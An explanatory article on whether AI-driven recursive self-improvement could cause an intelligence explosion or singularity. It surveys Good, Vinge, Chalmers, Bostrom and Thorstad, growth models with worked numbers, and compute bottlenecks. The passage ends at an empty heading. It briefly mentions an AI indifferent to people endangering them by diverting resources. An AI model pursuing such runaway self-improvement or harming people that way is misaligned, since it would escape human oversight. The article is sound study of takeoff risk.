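# Could AI set off a singularity, and what would very cheap energy and compute mean for AI and for people?

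## What is meant by a singularity, and who argued for it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work of improving AI, and progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. Designing a thinking machine takes thought, so a machine that thinks well enough could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good called the outcome of this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the word "singularity" to a 1983 opinion article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

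*Compute is* computing power, measured either in chips or in the operations they perform. *Training* is using compute to build a model, the program at the core of a modern AI system. *Inference* is running the finished model to do work. The same chips can often do both, so a company that has finished training a model can use them to run many copies of it.

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, and it rises when researchers find better methods. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles its chips and halves the compute each result requires has four times the effective compute. AI could in principle raise both factors. It could design better chips, which factories would then have to make, or find better methods, which run on existing chips.

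*Recursive self-improvement* means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. The term does not imply any particular speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses it whether people still do almost all the work or the work is fully automated, and whether the loop dies out or accelerates. *Intelligence explosion* is a narrower term for an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less.

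### Three claims under one name

People who say they expect a singularity may be making any of three claims about growth, and each needs very different evidence.

The most modest claim is that AI will speed up progress, which will then continue at the new pace. Growth at a steady percentage rate is exponential, but it can still be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that an ability that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. A tenfold speed-up would cut this to two years. Growth would still be exponential and would never become infinite, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats even this as potentially dangerous, because society would have to absorb a decade of AI progress every year.

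Super-exponential growth is a stronger claim, since the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. A measure of ability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would eventually overtake every exponential, but it would still be finite on every future date.

Mathematicians use "singularity" for growth that passes every finite level before some fixed date. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave the standard example in 1985, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed it in 1996 into a few lines that Chalmers quotes. The example assumes that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the engineers are themselves programs, each doubling also makes them work twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so infinitely many doublings fit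 inside four years. If some step in the cycle always takes at least a month, the intervals eventually stop shrinking, and growth is exponential and very fast but never infinite.

Hardly anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Writers who use such models mean that progress may follow the curve for a long time before some limit slows it. Population forecasts show how risky that assumption can be. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues found that if the accelerating growth of world population continued, the number of people would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites newer projections in which population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

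Chalmers sorts the uses of the word a little differently. The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and the strict sense means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. What Chalmers calls the core sense falls between these two. It means an intelligence explosion by the mechanism Good described, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite. Most of the serious argument is about that mechanism.

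### Good's argument and its hidden premise

Alan Turing raised the idea before Good, remarking in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, puts this remark near the start of a timeline of such ideas. An early version of Good's reasoning appears in Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed that this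 would happen in 1978.

The famous version of the argument came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He makes the argument itself in three sentences, which break down into the following steps.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
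2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, and therefore a better machine than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same in its turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good thought the first step would more likely than not come true within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on a date. The inference at step 3 is valid, though it looks too quick. People would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so if that machine is a better designer than people are, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next generation, provided that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer.

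The reasoning does not specify the size of each improvement. If every generation is 10% more able than the one before, ability passes a hundred times the human level at the 49th generation. Chalmers also considers a case in which a gain of 10% makes possible a next gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Improvement never stops, but ability levels off about 21% above where it began. To get an explosion, Good needs a further premise, that each gain in ability is enough to produce another at least as large. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, identifies it as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and names three ways in which it might fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, returns might diminish as in the example, or intelligence might be only weakly related to skill at design, so that more intelligent systems are not much better at building their successors. Good had called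 it "odds on" in 1962 that there is no such ceiling.

Even if the hidden premise is granted, the argument does not establish a timescale. Equal percentage gains at equal intervals produce ordinary exponential growth, and if each generation took ten years, the explosion would be slow. To argue for a fast explosion, Chalmers separately assumes that the new designers will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

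### What later writers changed

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, shifted the emphasis from the mechanism to its consequences for prediction. A colleague recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had already talked of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the arrival of minds greater than human ones. He wrote that past that point "our models must be discarded", and reported that science fiction writers, whose work is extrapolation, already felt an opaque wall across the future.

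Vinge also considered routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biology might improve the brain. Vinge distinguished a mind that is only faster ("weak superhumanity") from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The question points to a weakness in arguments based on computing speed alone. Vinge would have been surprised to see superhuman intelligence before 2005 or after 2030, so this forecast, unlike Good's, has a deadline that has not yet passed.

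Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the term popular, belongs to a different tradition. Yudkowsky later distinguished three schools, a division Chalmers adopts: an "event horizon" school around Vinge, an "intelligence explosion" school around Good, and an "accelerating change" school around Kurzweil, which focuses on the acceleration of technology in general. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2030, based on an estimate of when engineers could emulate a whole brain, and expected people to merge with their machines. His view of the singularity is also optimistic. In a passage Thorstad quotes, it reverses ageing, ends hunger and makes death "a soluble problem".

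Yudkowsky changed his position more than anyone else in this history. His 1996 essay extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but Chalmers notes that he later marked it obsolete and dropped the argument from hardware. According to Thorstad, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner. An overview from the institute instead describes AI as mainly a software problem that needs new insight. It warns that a powerful AI indifferent to people could endanger them without malice, by diverting scarce resources they need to survive.

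Chalmers made the argument precise enough to attack. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI, AI will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. The second premise depends on whether the method used to make the first AI can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Engineers can, however, keep improving a learning algorithm.

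Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't need the contested notion of general intelligence. It needs only one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and some connection between that ability and others that people care about. A sceptic can deny that such an ability exists or that the connection holds, or can expect a "defeater", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or the machines themselves would choose not to go on.

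In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focused on how fast machine intelligence would grow. In his model, as Thorstad describes it, the rate of growth equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of improvement requires. If the machine's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. In Bostrom's more explosive case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Thorstad reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures assume that the human designers keep up their original effort and that the machine's own contribution starts out equal to theirs. Bostrom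 judged a takeoff lasting between minutes and years much more likely than a slower one.

### Thorstad's objection and the replies to it

Thorstad's paper is the main philosophical case against a singularity. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but disputes the assumptions about growth. Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and that four features of the world count against it.

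Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Physical constraints such as energy, materials and the size of atoms rule out some ways to improve. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in compute produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

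Thorstad observes that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single comparison. Chalmers suggested that Turing was only a little better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. This comparison samples one moment, at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad also objects that Bostrom took Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a sign of what roughly constant effort can achieve, when the effort had in fact grown greatly. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept to its schedule only by adding many more people and much more money.

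The criticism of Bostrom succeeds. It is much less clear that falling research productivity also defeats the general argument, because the supply of researchers also grows in the loop Good imagined. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip capacity about three-million-fold, while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. If chips had been doing the research, the workforce might have grown far faster than the difficulty of the problem. This comparison is too generous to the loop, since twice the transistors need not mean twice the research, and new chips also require factories. Still, it makes the dispute a quantitative one about whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers.

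Thorstad's evidence on performance has a measurement problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that players' ratings in chess and Go are logarithms of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning. A program that gains the same number of rating points every year multiplies its odds by the same factor every year, so its progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds. Chalmers had similarly conceded in 2010 that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one. The objection is weaker for weather forecasts, where there is no obvious conversion of this kind.

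The Forethought paper is also relevant to the complaint that Chalmers sampled a single point. It agrees that returns measured over a limited range cannot establish that growth will run to infinity, but by the same mathematics they cannot rule it out. Past diminishing returns therefore do not settle the question in Thorstad's favor either.

*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, responds to the sceptics. It distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version has much stronger arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for safety. That limited claim seems right, because most of Thorstad's objections are to growth sustained over many orders of magnitude, and even a temporary burst of progress could do a great deal of harm. The paper also offers a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning for the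 strong version.

When the co-author presented the paper online, a critic questioned whether doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers in any useful sense, an assumption such models rely on heavily. The critic argued that copies of one system share its blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. The co-author replied that copies can retrain and work on different problems, and that a laboratory hiring more people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. Neither had data on what a large population of identical researchers would achieve.

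In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, issued a joint warning with other researchers and policy leaders, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. As Olson reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026), they said that AI that can automate its own development might fit a year of advances into weeks, though they called such an explosion far from certain. They pointed to evidence that AI already automates a sizeable share of the engineering at both companies, so the loop Good described is now partly running.

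## Under what conditions does self-improvement run away?

A loop in which AI improves AI can fade, hold a steady pace or accelerate. Which of these happens depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up the next one. A differential equation, which relates the rate at which something changes to its present size, makes this precise. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, and let dA/dt stand for the rate at which A rises. The simplest equation for a system that improves itself is

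dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the power p sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p, so the rate stays the same if p is 0, doubles if p is 1 and quadruples if p is 2.

Raising A from 2 to 4 takes twice as much improvement as raising it from 1 to 2, but the rate of improvement is 2^p times as high. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^p times as long as the one before. The table gives the results when the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings multiply A about a thousandfold.

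| Power p | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times the last | 1,023 years | a straight line |
| ½ | 1.41 times the last | about 75 years | slower than exponential |
| 1 | same as the last | 10 years | exponential |
| 1½ | 0.71 times the last | 3.3 years | infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | half the last | just under 2 years | infinite after 2 years |

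If the power is below 1, improvement never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling. If the power is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many fit into a finite time and the equation has a singularity in the strict sense. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that setting the power to 2 had this effect, and went on to show in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any power above 1 is enough. If A starts out growing at a rate of 100% a year, the singularity comes after one year when the power is 2, after ten years when it is 1.1, and after a hundred when it is 1.01.

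Growth of this kind has happened before. Over the last million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to the population itself, according to work by the economist Michael Kremer that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. That corresponds to a power of about 2.

### Two drags on research

To work out what p might be for AI, modellers have borrowed an equation from the economics of growth. Many economists in the early 1990s used models in which a larger research workforce made the economy grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this prediction, and proposed a modified model. If R is the number of researchers, its central equation is

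dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The other two Greek letters, lambda (λ) and beta (β), describe the drags.

Lambda (λ) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

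Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Earlier discoveries also make new ones easier by giving researchers better tools and more to build on, and β measures the net effect. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth a given group of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

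When λ is 1, research effort has to rise in proportion to A^β to keep growth steady. Chipmakers raised their effort about 18-fold while chip capacity rose roughly three-million-fold, and 18 is about 3,000,000 to the power 0.2. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, therefore puts β at about 0.2 for chips, but at about 3 for the American economy as a whole. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but much more slowly for chips.

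With a constant number of researchers, the power on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever β is positive, so the percentage growth rate of A falls over time. Steady exponential progress requires an exponentially growing workforce, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort eventually supports two doublings of A, and a workforce growing at 5% a year sustains progress of 10% a year.

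Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If software has improved faster, the ratio r is above 1.

### What full automation changes

Better software does not by itself produce more human researchers, but it does produce more artificial ones. Suppose that AI can do every part of the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that needs half as much compute to do one researcher's work can then do the work of twice as many. R is now proportional to A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

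dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a new constant. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September paper with Hinton among its co-authors, take this step in a mathematical supplement. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers win and the loop accelerates. This is the same as saying that r is above 1. At r = 1 progress is exponential, and below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last, even though no people are left to slow the work down.

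The weakest assumption here is that research labour rises in proportion to A. This is reasonable when A measures the efficiency of inference, because more efficient inference lets a developer run more copies of an AI system. But some software progress makes training more efficient, which gives a developer more capable systems rather than more copies. To use the same equation for both, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion to gains in training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

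Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of labour and leaves out increases in intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so where that brought larger gains. That is plausible, provided the model describes its two drags correctly.

Self-improvement may run away even if machines do only part of the research. In a model from Jones, machines perform a share α of research tasks and people perform the rest. Better ideas make the economy richer, a richer economy buys more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. The growth rate of A is n/(β − α), where n is the population growth rate. If β = ⅔ and the population grows by 1% a year, A grows by 1.5% a year with no automation, 3% when machines do a third of the tasks, and 15% when they do 60%. As their share reaches two-thirds,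 the denominator falls to zero and growth explodes.

This process requires a growing stock of machines, so it is not a software intelligence explosion. Jones also cautions that computers, lasers and the internet have been automating research for a century, yet American growth has not sped up. The model assumes that plentiful machines can make up for scarce people without limit. If some human tasks are indispensable, partial automation achieves much less.

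### A worked example

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the equation for full automation. They average the central estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. These estimates are very uncertain, but they illustrate how the model behaves.

1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
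2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances alone now need to double the efficiency of training. The next ones take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about 16 days.
4. Progress is ten times faster than at the start after about eight and a half doublings, when A has risen some 370-fold. This happens after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the old pace then takes about five weeks.

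A λ of 1.40 is odd because λ in Jones's equation normally describes duplication, which should hold it at or below 1. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. One explanation is that compute was also growing quickly in the years the data cover. Chan and colleagues say that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute, which would make the estimate of r too high. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the loop would just fail to accelerate, but fixing λ at 1 would also change the β estimated from the same data.

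A value above 1 might still be right for machines. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) argued that n times the processing capacity in one machine is worth much more than n separate scientists, because the machine's parts can share everything they know, while people have to talk to each other. Estimates from human research cannot show whether this is true.

In another respect, the example may be too cautious, because it starts from today's pace of progress. Chan and colleagues also estimate that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands. If that many artificial researchers started work at once, the first doubling could take far less than 4.5 months, unless they had to wait for compute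 to run experiments.

The ratio r determines whether the loop accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. If λ were 0.28 and β were 0.2, r would be 1.4, almost the same as before, but each doubling would take 95% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up would take more than six years instead of 17 months. Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the power 1 + λ − β, which is easy to confuse with the ratio. It also comes to 1.39 in the worked example, but only because β is close to 1 there.

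If the doublings in the example go on forever, their lengths add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or about 19 months, at which point A is infinite. In this model, the pace of progress is inversely proportional to the time left. Progress is ten times faster than at the start when a tenth of the 19 months remains. It is a hundred times faster when about six days remain, with the next doubling taking less than a day and a half, and a thousand times faster when about 14 hours remain.

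Nobody could train, test and deploy new systems on that timetable, so the equation must fail before month 19. Chan and colleagues agree that the infinity is impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have checked models of this type only against growth of a few percent a year.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

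Several earlier models of a singularity have the same structure but with hardware instead of software. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years if the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and falls proportionally faster if the community is larger. Machines that can do computer science enlarge the community, which makes the next machines cheaper, so the same budget buys more of them.

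Together, the two relations make a large community's growth rate rise with the square of its size, which is the case p = 2. If each year's spending would buy the equivalent of a tenth of the human community at the starting price, the community's size in the model becomes infinite after about 11 years. Cutting the budget to a tenth delays this only to about 21 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

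*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions. In its model, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers instead add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed grows at a rate proportional to its square. This is again the case p = 2, which has a singularity.

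The best-known version of the argument is simpler than either model: computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls the reasoning behind it Solomonoff's law, although Solomonoff's paper uses different figures. Hutter remarks that, if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

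Yudkowsky (1998), who popularized the short series, described it in a mailing-list post as an illustration of positive feedback and did not defend it as a forecast. He said that nothing justified extending the regular doublings forever, and he complained that the scenario considered only speed and ignored gains in intelligence.

### Why each turn of the loop takes time

In the equation dA/dt = k × A^p, every power that makes growth super-exponential also makes it infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that not all super-exponential growth does this. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), which rises only slightly faster than A, growth is doubly exponential and stays finite at every date. A quantity growing this way might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million in equal intervals, its logarithm doubling each time. Moravec had found the same thing in 2003, and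 Kurzweil thought this form of growth more plausible than one with a singularity. It could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly with that number, in proportion to log(A).

Ord's main objection is that a differential equation treats improvement as continuous, with even the smallest gain feeding back at once. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help find the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, a term that biologists use for populations and physicists use for nuclear chain reactions. Similarly, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

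Suppose every turn takes the same time and adds A² to A. Starting at 1, A goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and it passes ten trillion on the sixth turn. This is extremely fast, but A is never infinite, because each turn adds a finite amount and only finitely many turns can happen before any given date. In the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in turns, A reaches infinity at the end of the first turn.

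Growth in discrete turns can become infinite at a finite date only if two conditions both hold, and Ord proves that together they are enough.

- The lengths of all the turns, added up forever, come to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps have to fit into a finite time.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the turns continue.

Both conditions must hold. The 2, 1, ½ series meets them, since its turns add up to four years and speed doubles each time. Now suppose that each new generation of machines runs faster and finishes its turn sooner in proportion. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the turns take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, which add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. If it is n² times as fast, they take 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so a singularity is possible. Generation time therefore has to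 approach zero fast enough for the total time to be finite.

You can tell little about how fast or dangerous a process is from whether it has a singularity. Ord, for example, compares two loops. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth turn takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A. If A starts at 1 in both, each loop completes four turns in just over two years. By then A has 620 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. Only the second loop has a singularity, about a century after it starts.

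An infinite value can also be harmless. Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by the average time between failures. If the machine stops failing, this time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100%. Ord gives the same warning about time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on one kind of computer task, but it might still lack creativity or be bad at learning from few examples.

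### What happens when turns stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation time close to zero. The loops that might improve AI run at very different speeds. AI can take just seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools. It takes months to improve pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also make progress.

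Ord therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the turns get shorter and the growth rate rises, making progress super-exponential. Once the turns can't get any shorter, progress settles into a new, much faster exponential if each turn still yields roughly the same percentage gain. Progress then levels off as it nears some ceiling. An equation with a singularity could describe the second phase well but be badly wrong about what follows.

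The same point affects the 17-month example. Its last four doublings together take a little over three months, about as long as a single large training run can take today. Suppose software gains enlarge the AI workforce only once every three months. By a rough calculation, A then takes about two years instead of 17 months to rise 370-fold. At month 19, when A becomes infinite in the continuous model, it is still less than a hundred times its starting level in this one. Growth still accelerates, because each three-month step brings a larger percentage gain than the one before.

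Three months for every gain is probably too pessimistic, since a developer can use some improvements, such as cheaper inference, almost at once. The answer depends on how much of the progress has to wait for the slow loops, and outsiders know little about that. They can't work it out from doubling times, because a loop that doubles A every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage where models learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

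## What could hold the loop back?

In the equation for a fully automated loop, the growing difficulty of finding ideas (β) is the only force that slows progress. Real AI research also needs experiments, data, time and, for now, people to do the work that AI can't. A shortage of any of these could slow or stop the loop, even if the returns to research effort are above 1.

### Compute for experiments

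Researchers often can't tell whether a new method works until they train a model with it, which takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so if the AI workforce grew a thousandfold, each AI researcher would have about a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

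How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let R be the amount of research labour and C the amount of compute for experiments, and set both to 1 at the start. In a formula that economists often use, with equal weight on the two inputs, the speed of research is

speed = (½R^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes the square root of R × C. The table shows how much faster research goes if the workforce grows and compute does not.

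| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as fast | 2.00 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 2 | 30 times | about 250,000 times | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research is like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. Unlimited researchers can cut the thinking time to nothing, but the experiments take as long as before, so the project goes at most twice as fast. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute without limit.

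Economists have mostly found values below 1 for labour and capital in other industries. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), these estimates imply maximum research speeds between 2 and about 100 times the present speed. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing gives a maximum of five or six times the present speed. Research could not stay at that maximum, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

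*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. Its model is close to Jones's equation, except that research effort depends on both labour and compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as before. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and the loop can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, though, a constant team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

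Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should have raised its compute per employee by a larger percentage than the change in relative prices, and otherwise by a smaller one. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They combined headcounts, wages and chip rental prices with published estimates of the compute used in training. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough for a software intelligence explosion.

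In a second version of the model, the input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two versions give different results because the price of a unit of compute fell, but the largest training runs grew so much that an experiment close to their size became more expensive. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without these experiments.

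So the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If a test of a fixed size stays informative, better algorithms let a laboratory run more and more such tests on the same chips. If a test has to use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest run, the number of tests depends only on how the laboratory divides its chips between research and training. Better algorithms don't change that number, because they make both uses more efficient by the same factor. A laboratory that can learn from tests a thousandth the size of the largest run can do a thousand times as many as it could at full size, but that number also stays constant while the workforce grows. To keep raising it, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

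The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, so the data offer little evidence of how companies would respond if it did. The newer estimate for OpenAI puts compute for experiments at about nine times that for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the estimated elasticity, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would. When Whitfill and Wu recalculated the price of compute as a check, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the critical value of 1. In a paper with Cunningham and other colleagues, they call the findings inconclusive.

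Forethought argues from history that AI progress does not depend on frontier-sized experiments. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet progress has not slowed as it should have if it depended on them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls this a fair point but objects that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of top chips. Tests of that size may reveal what works at the frontier when truly small ones would not.

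Some ideas do come from very small tests. In the nanogpt speedrun, a public contest, people and AI agents try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that developers of frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2 have adopted Muon, a training method from the contest. This one success does not show how many other ideas fail to transfer to large models.

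Forethought also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early, which has no real equivalent in a washing machine factory. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In the table, those two values give similar results for a hundredfold larger workforce but very different ones for a millionfold larger one, so on this view limited compute would become a serious constraint only late in the process. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

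### Discoveries that pay off only at scale

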